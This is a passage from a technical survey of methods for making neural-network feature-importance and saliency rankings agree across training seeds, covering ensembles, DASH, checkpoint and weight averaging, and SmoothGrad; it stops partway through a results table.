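Averages of absolute values measure how strongly a typical single network responds to a feature. Someone about to deploy one of these networks may well want to know that feature a can change its output strongly in either direction. But the signed average is better for learning about the data.

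Signs should be kept only while averaging over networks. Averaging signed gradients over inputs would erase any feature that raises the output for some examples and lowers it for others, such as the squared feature in the simulation by Pizarroso and colleagues. The score for a whole dataset is therefore

$$s_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial z^{(m)}}{\partial x_j}(x_n)\right|$$

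where $z^{(m)}$ is the logit of network m, after any rescaling.

### Averaging logits and averaging losses

Differentiation is linear, so the mean of the networks' logit gradients equals the gradient of their mean logit. The signed average is therefore the input gradient of a real classifier, the ensemble that averages the M logits, and an analyst can compute it with a single backward pass through that ensemble. Rescaling each network's gradients before averaging gives the gradient of a weighted mean logit, which corresponds to a slightly different ensemble.

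This does not carry over to the loss. The mean of the networks' loss gradients is the gradient of their mean loss, but the ensemble's own loss is not the mean of theirs, because cross-entropy is not linear in the logits. Take two networks with one varying logit each and an input whose correct label is 1:

| | Logit | Error | Logit gradient | Loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 4 | −0.018 | (4, 1) | (−0.07, −0.02) |
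| Network B | −1 | −0.731 | (1, 2) | (−0.73, −1.46) |
| Mean of the two gradients | | | (2.5, 1.5) | (−0.40, −0.74) |
| Ensemble with the mean logit | 1.5 | −0.182 | (2.5, 1.5) | (−0.46, −0.27) |

The first feature ranks higher under either gradient of the ensemble, but the second ranks higher under the mean of the loss gradients. Network B misclassifies the input, so its loss gradient is much larger and nearly determines the mean. Differentiating the loss of the averaged logits fixes this.

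The ranking can still depend on which outputs are averaged. Averaging the two networks' probabilities instead of their logits ranks the second feature first, because A's probability is so close to 1 that it hardly changes with the input. An analyst explaining a deployed ensemble should differentiate the average that the ensemble uses.

### How much agreement improves

To test averaging on input gradients, Black and colleagues drew ensembles of 5, 10, 15 and 20 networks from the pools they had already trained. For each tabular dataset, they compared 24 ensembles of each size in pairs at every test input. On average, ensembling doubled the agreement on their main measures, and larger ensembles agreed more. Shared networks would have artificially raised the agreement, but the pools were large enough for the ensembles to have none in common.

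Black and colleagues describe agreement as growing linearly with the number of networks. That can only hold over a short range, since agreement can't exceed 1, and the formula for $c_M$ predicts that most of the gain comes early. On German Credit, the Spearman correlation between single networks was 0.25. If the formula is roughly right for rank correlations too, the correlation would be about 0.63 between ensembles of 5 networks and about 0.87 between ensembles of 20.

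Some of the agreement gained by averaging may come from features that rank high for every customer. Black and colleagues measured the similarity between different inputs only for single networks. Averaging could raise this baseline similarity too, so the improvement in explaining individual customers may be less than twofold.

Higher agreement doesn't prove that the averaged ranking is more correct. In *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested whether averaging helps find relevant features. They used knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that have no relation to the label beyond what the originals explain. A feature is selected only if it scores clearly higher than its knockoff, which limits the share of false discoveries. Averaging importance scores over many good models, instead of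 using only the best one, consistently increased power, the share of relevant features that are selected. This is encouraging, but the models differed in their settings and epochs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of averaging over seeds.

### Ensembles that abstain

Retraining an ensemble's members can also change its predictions when the vote is close. Black and colleagues therefore propose selective ensembles, which can abstain. Each network votes for a class, and the ensemble gives no answer if a two-sided binomial test shows that the split between the top two classes could plausibly have come from a fair coin.

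A selective ensemble with significance level α has at most an α probability of returning a class other than the one most commonly predicted over all seeds. If the ensembles abstain on a share β of inputs, two of them give different outputs on at most a share 2(α + β) of inputs, counting an abstention as an output.

At the 5% level, an ensemble of five or fewer networks abstains on every input, because even a unanimous vote of five has a p-value of 0.0625 under the test. To answer, an ensemble of ten needs a split of at least 9 to 1, and an ensemble of 20 needs at least 15 to 5. In the experiments, ensembles of 20 abstained on 16.5% of German Credit customers and on 1.4% to 3.6% of inputs in the other six datasets. When they answered, no two ensembles disagreed in any comparison. Ordinary ensembles of 20 still disagreed on 15.5% of German Credit customers.

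Abstentions can fall unevenly. Ensembles of 20 abstained on 20.5% of the younger German Credit customers and 13.0% of the older ones.

Selective ensembles also had more consistent saliency on datasets where they abstained often, such as German Credit. But this gain comes from dropping inputs, and the gradients at the remaining inputs are no more consistent than before. The abstention test uses only the networks' votes, so it can't detect inputs where the networks predict the same class but rank the features differently. This is usually the case on the Seizure data, where ensembles of 20 networks abstain on only 1.4% of inputs.

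### DASH and tied features

A similar test can be applied to pairs of features. This is part of DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP, the method that Caraker and colleagues offer as a way around their impossibility theorem. In its simplest form, DASH averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over M models trained with different seeds. For features j and k, let $D_m$ be the difference between their scores in model m, $\bar D$ the average difference and $\hat\sigma$ its standard deviation across models. The test statistic is

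$$Z_{jk}=\frac{|\bar D|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}}$$

If Z is below 1.96, the analyst reports the two features as tied. It makes sense to compute the difference within each model because the scores of two interchangeable features tend to move in opposite directions, and separate error bars would not show this.

With the five models that Caraker and colleagues recommend for a first check, the test's 5% threshold is 2.78, not the 1.96 used for large samples. Thirty features make 435 pairs, so about 22 would pass by chance even if no pair really differed. The results also may not give a single clear ranking, because feature a can be tied with b, and b with c, while a ranks clearly above c.

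A significant gap also doesn't mean that single models rank the features in the same order. With 25 models and Z = 1.96, the average gap is 0.39 standard deviations, and a single model reverses the order about 35% of the time. Caraker and colleagues put the rate at roughly 2.5% for this threshold, but their formula gives about 35%.

A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), describes a longer version of DASH. This version trains 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings and lets each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features, which forces different models to rely on different members of a correlated group. It then discards the less accurate models, selects up to 30 that differ most in the features they use, and averages their SHAP values. It keeps the signs of these values while averaging over models, so it avoids the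 simple version's noise floor.

Caraker and colleagues compared the long version with plain averaging over 30 seeds and with the usual practice of explaining the best of 30 tuned models. They repeated each method 50 times and averaged the Spearman correlation between the resulting rankings:

| Data | Best single model | Average over seeds | Long version of DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
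| Simulated, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Averaging over seeds alone provides most of the improvement on the breast cancer data and all of it on the linear data. The additional techniques help where relationships are nonlinear or correlations overlap in complicated ways. Varying the settings also changes what the average describes, from a single training procedure to a family of them.

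The long version also reports an instability index for each feature, which is the spread of its SHAP values across models divided by its importance. In simulated data, the index had a rank correlation of about −0.99 with true importance. Caraker and colleagues present this as a validation, but it suggests that the index mostly reproduces the importance ranking in reverse, because dividing by a low importance gives a high index. The pairwise test is more useful for deciding which feature orderings to trust.

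Nearly all the evidence for DASH comes from SHAP values of boosted trees. The small experiment with neural networks checked that the pairwise test picks out unstable pairs and did not measure how much averaging helps. The arithmetic applies to any score from independent runs, so it should hold for input gradients too, but the gains may differ in size.

### How many networks to train

Caraker and colleagues give a formula for the number of models. Let Δ be the true gap between two features' mean scores and σ the standard deviation of the difference across models. The average difference over M models has a standard deviation of σ/√M, so it has the wrong sign with a probability of about Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This falls to 5% when Δ√M/σ reaches 1.645, and squaring gives

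$$M_{\min}=\left\lceil 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\right\rceil$$

If the standard deviation is twice the gap, M is 2.71 × 4 = 10.84, which rounds up to 11 networks. If it is five times the gap, the analyst needs 68 networks.

When the standard deviation is twice the gap, averaging over 11 networks gives the right order 95% of the time. But Z exceeds 1.96 only about 38% of the time, so an analyst who follows the test would usually report a tie. Detecting the gap 80% of the time takes 32 networks, because the multiplier rises from 2.71 to about 7.85.

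Two interchangeable features have a gap of zero, so no number of networks can separate them, and a tie is the right answer. The hardest cases in practice are features that differ slightly. In the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei have a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations, which takes 120 models to resolve. Averages of 25 models still reversed their order 29.8% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so every average probably used the same ones.

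Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating the formula's Δ and σ from a pilot of five models, but five is too few to estimate a small gap. If the standard deviation is twice the true gap, the estimated gap could easily be 89% too high or too low, and the formula would then give a required number of networks anywhere from 4 to nearly 1,000. It seems better to decide in advance on the smallest gap that would matter and use the pilot only to estimate σ.

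The average is also sensitive to a failed run, since one network with very large gradients can shift it by any amount. The median is much more robust but needs about 57% more networks for the same precision when scores are normally distributed. Dropping the most extreme 5% of scores at each end before averaging reduces precision by less than 1%.

### What the average does not describe

Averaging the linear models with weights (0.70, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.70) gives (0.50, 0.50), which matches neither model. These are the weights of an ensemble that outputs the mean logit, so unless someone deploys that ensemble, the averaged ranking does not explain any decision that anyone has received. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues themselves advise reporting that model's scores with a warning about instability.

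Caraker and colleagues' simulation of a lender shows how easily the two purposes get mixed up. They trained 25 XGBoost models on loan applications with several correlated types of income. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the model. Averaging gave every applicant a single stable reason, which they count as a solution. But if one model made the decision, the stable reason may not be why that model rejected the applicant. The lender could give honest reasons by using the ensemble to make decisions and explaining the ensemble's output.

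An average can also blend different strategies. If half the networks recognise a bird by its beak and half by its feet, the average highlights both moderately, although no network uses both. If half the networks respond to a feature with a gradient of +1 and half with −1, the signed average is zero, although every network depends on the feature. Caraker and colleagues say that averaging over models with different functional forms "introduces noise". That seems slightly inaccurate, since an average of independent runs always varies less than a single run, and averaging still improved stability in their nonlinear simulations. Instead, the average becomes harder to interpret. A large standard deviation across networks is the warning sign, and plotting the individual gradients or clustering the networks before averaging shows whether there are separate groups.

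Averaging does not remove problems that all the networks share, such as shortcuts, suppressor variables and feature leakage. Woerl and colleagues note that their averages still depend on the architecture and the training settings, and they see no obvious way to define a fair set of architectures to average over. A small standard error therefore means only that the analyst has measured the mean gradient for this training procedure precisely.

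The averaged models also share the same training data, which influences their importance scores. In one simulation, Caraker and colleagues crossed seven samples of data with seven sets of model seeds. For the best single model, the choice of model caused 41% of the variation in importance scores and the data sample caused 38%. After averaging with DASH, the model's share fell to 16% and the data sample's rose to 74%. Once averaging has removed most of the seed's effect, adding more seeds has little benefit, and the analyst learns more by resampling the data.

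The most practical objection is that training 30 networks takes 30 times as much computation as training one, although they can train in parallel. Woerl and colleagues ran all their experiments on one desktop computer with a single graphics card, but with small images. When repeated training isn't feasible, they suggest Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, the method least affected by the seed in their tests. Averaging over checkpoints takes far less computation, but those checkpoints all come from one run.

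### Pretrained models

Many networks start from a pretrained model, and the analyst varies only the fine-tuning seed. The runs are then independent given the pretrained weights, but they all inherit whatever is peculiar to those weights. If a is the variance due to the starting weights and b the remaining variance, the noise in an average of M runs from one starting point is

$$a+\frac{b}{M}$$

and a never shrinks. In the ResNet18 experiment by Woerl and colleagues, the initial weights accounted for only about an eighth of the variance. Even so, averaging any number of networks with the same initial weights could not raise the signal-to-noise ratio above about 2. With independent initial weights there is no such limit.

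For pretrained models the inherited part could be larger, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. Comparing fine-tuning runs doesn't reveal this part, because all the runs share it. This may explain why Black and colleagues' colon tissue networks agreed much better across seeds than their Fashion-MNIST networks. All the colon networks started from the same ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, while the Fashion-MNIST networks started from scratch.

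Caraker and colleagues saw a similar contrast in DistilBERT, measuring each word's importance by the attention it receives. Across five fine-tuning seeds, 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. When they added random noise to the attention weights instead, the share was 88%. This shows that fine-tuning with different seeds reaches only a small part of the space around the pretrained weights. The 88% doesn't estimate the effect of new pretraining, because random noise is a poor imitation of a second pretraining run.

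An average over fine-tuning seeds describes what networks built from one pretrained model respond to. That is enough for a company that will keep using the same pretrained model. A scientist would want several separately pretrained models, ideally with the same architecture and pretraining data, because differences in either would also contribute to the spread between models.

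## Averaging over checkpoints of one training run

A training run produces thousands of sets of weights, and saving a few dozen of them takes only disk space. An analyst who can't do 30 runs might therefore average over the checkpoints of a single run. This removes some of the noise in a ranking, but usually not the part that depends on the seed.

### Averaging saliency or averaging weights

An analyst can compute the input gradient at every checkpoint and average the results, which gives the gradient of an ensemble of the checkpoints. The analyst can also average the checkpoints' weights and compute the gradient of the resulting network. The two methods agree in a linear model, where the input gradient equals the weights, but they can rank features differently in a nonlinear network.

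Suppose a network computes uvx₁ + 1.2x₂, so its derivative is uv with respect to x₁ and 1.2 with respect to x₂. One checkpoint has (u, v) = (2, 0.5) and another has (0.5, 2). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 at both, so x₂ ranks first at each checkpoint and in the average of their gradients. Averaging the weights instead gives (u, v) = (1.25, 1.25), which raises the derivative with respect to x₁ to about 1.56, so x₁ ranks first.

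The gap shrinks quickly as the checkpoints get closer. At (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) the derivative is 0.99, compared with 1 for the averaged weights. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, give the general argument for a network's predictions. Let $\bar w$ be the average weights and $\Delta_t$ the deviation of checkpoint t from them. If the prediction f varies smoothly with the weights, then

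$$f(w_t)=f(\bar w)+\nabla f(\bar w)\cdot\Delta_t+O(\|\Delta_t\|^2)$$

The deviations add up to zero, so the middle term cancels in the average. The averaged weights therefore give a prediction that differs from the average of the predictions only by terms of the order of the squared deviations. The same holds for the input gradient wherever it varies smoothly with the weights. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so the match may be worse for gradients than for predictions.

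Izmailov and colleagues tested the argument by comparing predictions, not gradients, from a 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Consecutive checkpoints gave the same label to at most 87.3% of the test images, while the weight-averaged network and the ensemble agreed on 95.3%.

Weight averaging has the advantage of producing a single deployable network, so its saliency can explain actual decisions. That network can also be much more accurate than the individual checkpoints. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a network at a fixed learning rate, the checkpoints had an accuracy of about 65%, but averaging their weights from epoch 140 to epoch 300 gave 81.7%. A network with batch normalisation needs one more pass over the training data after averaging, to recompute its normalisation statistics.

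Networks from different seeds usually have weights too far apart to average. In the small example, weights of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a derivative of 1, but their average gives a derivative of zero. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that the weight vectors of image networks trained from two initialisations were nearly orthogonal.

Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022), in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, averaged weights across seeds, using a shallow network that outputs an importance score for every feature. On simulated data with ten features, averages over ten seeds ranked the three relevant features in the right order in all ten repetitions, even though averaging can raise the loss. Ordinary saliency from single networks swapped the first two features in five of ten runs. Averaging had an advantage in this comparison, because each repetition used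 at least ten trained networks instead of one. The method worked less well with five hidden layers.

### What checkpoint averaging can remove

Write a feature's gradient at checkpoint t of run m as μ + bₘ + eₘₜ. Here μ is the mean over all seeds, bₘ is the deviation that run m keeps throughout, and eₘₜ is the fluctuation at one checkpoint. Let B be the variance of bₘ between seeds and W the variance of eₘₜ within a run. Averaging T checkpoints of one run shrinks the fluctuations but leaves bₘ untouched. If the fluctuations are independent, the remaining variance is

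$$B+\frac{W}{T}$$

An average over M seeds, with one checkpoint from each, shrinks both parts, by the square-root law for independent runs:

$$\frac{B+W}{M}$$

With B = 0.8 and W = 0.2, the difference is large:

| Average over | Remaining variance |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 1.00 |
| Ten checkpoints of one run | 0.82 |
| Unlimited checkpoints of one run | 0.80 |
| Two seeds, one checkpoint each | 0.50 |
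| Two seeds, ten checkpoints each | 0.41 |
| Ten seeds, one checkpoint each | 0.10 |

Whenever B is larger than W, two seeds do better than any number of checkpoints from one run. If the values were reversed, with B = 0.2 and W = 0.8, ten checkpoints would do better than two seeds, leaving 0.28 rather than 0.50. In a linear model with a single best solution, B falls to zero if training lasts long enough, so one long run can replace many short ones. In deep networks, B is not guaranteed to fall to zero.

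Averaging real checkpoints reduces the variance less than the formula gives, because neighbouring checkpoints share part of their fluctuation. Suppose each checkpoint keeps 90% of the previous one's deviation, as in the earlier example of two strongly correlated features 100 steps apart. Averaging ten checkpoints then leaves a variance of 0.95 instead of 0.82, about the same as averaging 1.4 independent ones. Spacing the checkpoints further apart lowers the variance, but not below B.

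An analyst can estimate the between-run variance B and the within-run variance W from a few runs. With ten well-spaced late checkpoints from each of five seeds, the variance within runs estimates W, and the variance of the five run averages estimates B + W/10. Published values for input gradients seem to be lacking.

The closest figures are for predictions, not saliency. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how much their predicted probabilities for photographs of house numbers differed within groups of five networks. The Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.384 for independent runs and 0.153 for checkpoints of one run. When differences in probability are small, this divergence is roughly proportional to their square, so the within-run share of the variance would be about 40%. If saliency behaved the same way, averaging ten checkpoints of one run would still leave 64%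 of the variance, assuming the within-run variation was independent between checkpoints. But networks with similar predictions can have quite different gradients, so the within-run share for saliency could be larger or smaller.

### Which epochs to include

Early checkpoints may come from a network that has not yet learned the task. Suppose the first feature has a derivative of 0.1 at four early checkpoints and 0.5 at six late ones, while the second has a derivative of 0.4 throughout. The averages are 0.34 and 0.40, so the second feature ranks first, although the first has the larger derivative at every late checkpoint. This error is a bias, so saving more checkpoints over the same period would not correct it.

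Loss gradients make the problem worse because they shrink as the network becomes confident. If the typical error on the correct class falls from 0.5 to 0.05, one early checkpoint counts as much in the average as ten late ones. Using logit gradients, or dividing each checkpoint's gradients by their average length, avoids this.

Including early checkpoints in the average can also make different seeds look more consistent. *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) follows explanations through training for networks that predict which protein fragments an immune cell's receptor will recognise. Early in training, one network showed a cluster of explanations centred on a particular loop of the receptor, and this cluster appeared with all three seeds. The methods were attention-based scores and Grad-CAM, not input gradients. Still, if every run goes through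 the same early phase, including that phase raises the agreement between seeds without providing any information about the finished networks.

Averaging is safer if it starts after the validation loss has levelled off and if the starting point is chosen before any ranking is examined. Izmailov and colleagues usually began after about 75% of the normal training time. An exponential moving average instead reduces the influence of older weights a little at every step. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx, 2024) reports that this improves accuracy on new data and makes predictions more consistent. These results are encouraging, but they are not a test of saliency.

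Checkpoint averaging helps more when the learning rate stays high or moves in cycles. If the rate falls almost to zero, late checkpoints are nearly identical, so there is little jitter to average away.

### Direct tests of averaged saliency

Few studies have averaged input gradients over the checkpoints of a run and then compared runs. In the clearest test, Gyawali and colleagues trained five networks from different initial weights on each of two image datasets. For every epoch they averaged the absolute input gradients over a sample of test images, then averaged these scores over all epochs. They compared the result with the usual choice, the scores from the epoch with the lowest validation loss.

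Averaging over epochs clearly raised the correlation between the five runs on MNIST, but raised it only slightly on CIFAR-10. The variance formula predicts a small improvement on CIFAR-10 if most of the variation there is between seeds. The gain on MNIST is harder to interpret because the average included every epoch from the first onward, and some of the agreement may come from an early phase that all runs share. Averaging absolute values over epochs, like averaging them over seeds, also leaves a minimum score that depends on how much the gradients vary.

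Gyawali and colleagues also simulated data with 500 features, 25 of which mattered, and trained five networks for 300 epochs each. They selected features using knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features used to limit false discoveries. Averaging over epochs made the lists of selected features more similar between runs.

On real data, averaging scores over every model could select fewer features than using the best model alone. Gyawali and colleagues trained networks on measurements of 7,596 proteins from 675 people, some with Alzheimer's disease. They used 20 strengths of regularisation and trained for 200 epochs at each, which gave 4,000 sets of scores. The single best model selected 46 proteins, the average over all 4,000 selected 8, and the average over the 100 with the lowest validation loss selected 60. The researchers attribute the low count to the many poor models in the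 full average. Nobody knows which proteins truly matter, so a longer list is not necessarily better, though the method aims to keep false discoveries to 20%. On breast cancer data, the average over all models selected 12 features and the best model selected 3, so including poor checkpoints does not always shorten the list.

### Aggressive weight averaging

In 2019 Madhyastha and Jain used averaged weights in an early attempt to make saliency agree across seeds. They trained text classifiers with ten seeds on film reviews, news, tweets and hospital notes. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important units of text differed between seeds. If that figure is a Jaccard distance, the measure they use elsewhere, the lists from two seeds still shared about 57% to 75% of their entries.

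Their remedy, aggressive stochastic weight averaging, changes the training itself:

1. Start a running average $\bar w$ at the network's initial weights.
2. At every batch, add the current weights w to the average. If it already contains n sets of weights, the update is $\bar w \leftarrow \bar w + (w-\bar w)/(n+1)$.
3. Take an ordinary training step from w, not from the average.
4. At the end of the epoch, replace the network's weights with $\bar w$ and start the next epoch from there.

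Izmailov and colleagues, by contrast, start averaging late and never put the average back into training. Madhyastha and Jain also tried updating the average only when the weights had changed more than usual, which performed about the same.

The tests of gradient-based explanations used two datasets, short film reviews and the hospital notes of patients who might have diabetes. With averaging over checkpoints, networks trained from different seeds agreed more on which 20% of the text was most important. Accuracy also varied less between seeds. For convolutional networks on the diabetes notes, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 2.26 to 0.25 percentage points, but average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.9%. Accuracy rose slightly on four of the other five datasets in that comparison.

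The improvement between seeds can arise because the method feeds the average back into training, which changes where each run ends. Averaging within a run should otherwise leave B unchanged. Suppose every ordinary epoch would move the weights the same distance in the same direction. The first epoch then moves the average by half that distance, the second by a quarter, the third by a sixth, and so on. After 20 epochs, the weights have moved only about 1.8 times that distance.

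Some of the stability may therefore come from training the networks less. All of them started from the same pretrained word vectors, so networks that change less during training have more in common. The lower accuracy on the diabetes notes fits this explanation but does not prove it. Comparing the method with ordinary training at a quickly falling learning rate would show how much the averaging itself contributes.

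### Snapshot ensembles

Snapshot ensembling is meant to produce more varied checkpoints from one run. The learning rate rises sharply and falls again in repeated cycles, and the weights are saved at each low point. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, notes that the snapshots typically stay in the same basin, or valley, of the loss, which limits how different they can be.

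Whitaker and Whitley (2023), in *Interpretable Diversity Analysis*, compared two snapshots of an image network, taken 40 epochs apart, with two networks made by deleting complementary halves of the same parent's weights and retraining. They computed saliency maps for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For one picture of a puppy and a kitten, the maps from the parent and both snapshots highlighted the puppy, while one pruned network's map highlighted the puppy and the other's highlighted the kitten. An average of the two snapshots' maps would have highlighted the puppy, as the parent's did.

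One photograph is weak evidence, and the measurements of the networks' internal features are not much stronger. Whitaker and Whitley converted images of what each unit responds to most into 64-bit codes and counted the bits that differed. With one type of code, the average difference was 30.85 bits for the snapshots and 31.16 for the pruned networks. Random codes would differ in 32 bits on average, so by this measure the images in both comparisons were barely more alike than unrelated images. Whitaker and Whitley did not average the saliency maps or repeat the experiment with other seeds.

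### Sampling weights around a trained network

Bayesian methods replace the single set of trained weights with a posterior, a probability distribution that gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) defines a feature's Bayesian explanation as its average relevance over this distribution. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) uses the distribution to measure how uncertain an explanation is. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) draws several networks from the distribution, explains each one, and combines the maps into a union, which covers every network's strategies, or an intersection, which keeps what the networks share.

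Averaging over a full posterior could remove variation between seeds, because the posterior would cover all the solutions that different seeds can reach. Computing the posterior for a deep network is impractical, and common approximations stay near one solution. SWAG, for example, fits a normal distribution to the weights from the last phase of one run. Its extension Multi-SWAG combines several runs, so it requires training the network several times.

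In the house-number test, Fort and colleagues found a divergence of 0.384 for separate seeds, compared with 0.155 for weights sampled in random directions around one solution and 0.034 for a simple approximation similar to SWAG. They also tried a sampling method with a cyclical learning rate, designed to move between solutions, but its predictions still varied less than those of separately trained networks.

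Averaging slightly altered copies of each network can still improve agreement between networks on saliency. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, took 24 networks trained from different initial weights on home-equity loan data with 23 features. They made 20 copies of each network, added random noise to the first-layer biases, and averaged the copies. The share of top-five features on which two networks agreed, including the sign, rose from about 0.62 to 0.74 with almost no change in accuracy.

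This does not contradict the variance formula, because the formula assumes that averaging leaves the run's own deviation bₘ unchanged. Shifting the biases moves the points at which ReLU units switch on and off, so averaging the copies gives a smoother function than the original network. Smoothing apparently removes fine detail that accounts for some of the differences between seeds. Averaging checkpoints could have a similar effect, but Ley and colleagues did not test it.

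Additional seeds still helped. Ley and colleagues needed ensembles of 12 separately trained networks for two explanations to contain exactly the same top five features, with the same signs, about 40% of the time. They reached the same level with two networks by adding noise and sampling weights along a path of low loss between them. As they added more noise, agreement sometimes kept rising even after accuracy had begun to fall, so they chose noise levels that lowered accuracy by no more than 1%.

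## Making the gradients themselves steadier

Ley and colleagues averaged perturbed copies of each network, which made its function smoother, and the top features then matched more closely across networks. An analyst can smooth gradients more directly, without many training runs or checkpoints, by blurring a network's function after training or by changing the training to produce a smoother network. Either approach may make saliency less sensitive to small changes in the input, but its effect on retrained networks needs a separate test.

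### SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred function

SmoothGrad adds normal noise z, with standard deviation σ, to every feature and averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. Since differentiation is linear, the average of the gradients is the gradient of an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla f(x+z)\big]=\nabla f_\sigma(x),\qquad f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(x+z)\big]$$

The function $f_\sigma$ is a blurred version of the network. Blurring multiplies the slope of a sine wave of frequency ω by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$, so it flattens rapid fluctuations and keeps slow trends.

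The two earlier functions of a house's number of rooms, 2a + b and 2a + b + 0.5 sin(2πb), have derivatives with respect to b of 1 and 4.14 when b is a whole number. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian input noise with σ = 0.5 reduces the 4.14 to 1.02. Both functions then rank a first, because their derivative with respect to a is 2.

Blurring does not steady the ranking of two identical features. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so the models with weights (0.70, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.70) still rank the features in opposite orders at any σ.

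A result called Stein's lemma explains the difference between these cases. It expresses the smoothed gradient through the network's outputs alone:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\frac{z}{\sigma^2}\,f(x+z)\Big]$$

For two networks f and g, it follows that

$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x)-\nabla g_\sigma(x)\|\le\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_z\big[(f(x+z)-g(x+z))^2\big]}$$

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) use this inequality to compare two sets of weights, but it holds for any two networks, including two trained from different seeds. If the networks' outputs typically differ by 0.1 on the noisy copies and σ is 0.5, the difference between their smoothed gradients has length at most 0.2. The difference between their plain gradients has no such limit, because even a tiny difference in output can change steeply with the input.

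However, the networks must agree on the noisy copies as well as on real data. The two linear models differ by 0.4(x₁ − x₂), which is zero whenever the features are equal. Noise makes the features unequal, so the models' outputs typically differ by 0.57σ. The inequality then allows a gap of 0.57 between the gradients, which is exactly the gap they have. SmoothGrad should therefore remove seed differences caused by ripples, but not those caused by interchangeable features. This is consistent with its modest advantage over plain gradients in the seed experiments on photographs.

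### A bound on the effect of one training example

Ye and Farnia ask how much saliency depends on the training sample. They take two training sets, S and S′, that differ in one of their n examples, and measure how far each resulting map lies from the average map over all training sets and runs. The stability error is the largest possible gap between the two expected distances:

$$\epsilon_{\text{stab}}=\sup_{S,S',x}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\|\phi_S(x)-\bar\phi(x)\|-\|\phi_{S'}(x)-\bar\phi(x)\|\big]$$

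For plain gradients, they consider T steps of stochastic gradient descent with a step size of at most c/t at step t. With p = 1/(1 + βc), their bound is

$$\epsilon_{\text{stab}}\le\frac{\Gamma\,T}{p\,(n-1)}\Big(\frac{2cL}{T}\Big)^{p}$$

Here L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with them, and Γ depends mainly on the sizes of the weight matrices. The bound falls as the training set grows and rises with longer training. SmoothGrad multiplies it by

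$$\Big(\frac{K}{\sigma}\Big)^{p}$$

where K is another constant that depends on the weight matrices. Once σ exceeds K, smoothing lowers the bound, and the bound goes to zero as σ grows.

The paper's introduction describes this as an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, but the exponent p makes it weaker. When βc = 9, p is 0.1, so doubling σ lowers the bound by only 7%. In deep networks β can be very large, so the guaranteed benefit may be close to zero.

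The bound also does not cover a change of seed, because the proof assumes that both runs start from the same weights. It therefore applies to the test in which Black and colleagues kept the seed and removed one training example. Even the definition of the stability error can miss disagreement between seeds. Suppose the seed sets a feature's gradient to +1 or −1 by a coin flip, whatever the data. Every run is then at a distance of 1 from the average of zero, so the stability error is zero even though the gradient's sign depends entirely on the seed.

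### The cost in fidelity

Ye and Farnia call the distance between the smoothed map and the plain one the fidelity error. For m input features, they bound it by

$$\epsilon_{\text{fid}}\le\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

where Λ again depends on the weight matrices. The proof relies on activation functions without kinks, which rules out ReLU. A rising upper bound also doesn't prove that the error itself rises, so the experiments matter more here.

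Low fidelity in this sense is not always a fault. The unit max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) has a gradient of zero at x₁ = x₂ = 1. With σ = 0.5, about 8% of the noisy copies of this input activate the unit, so SmoothGrad gives each feature a derivative of −0.08. This captures an influence that the plain gradient misses, but it no longer describes how the unit responds to a tiny change in the input.

### SmoothGrad on retrained networks

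Ye and Farnia tested retrained networks by splitting the training images of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet into separate halves, training one network on each half and comparing the two networks' maps on test images. As σ increased, the maps became more similar to each other and less similar to the plain gradients.

The closer distance is weak evidence, because blurring also shrinks gradients, which brings any two maps closer together. Comparisons of structure and of top pixels are more informative. For these, Ye and Farnia used 512 ImageNet test images, 100 noisy copies per map and noise equal to 15% of the pixel range. They compared the 500 highest-ranked pixels by Jaccard similarity. They also compared published networks with different training recipes or architectures, including Swin-T, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional design:

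| Networks compared | SSIM, plain | SSIM, smoothed | Top-500 similarity, plain | Top-500 similarity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, separate halves of the data | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
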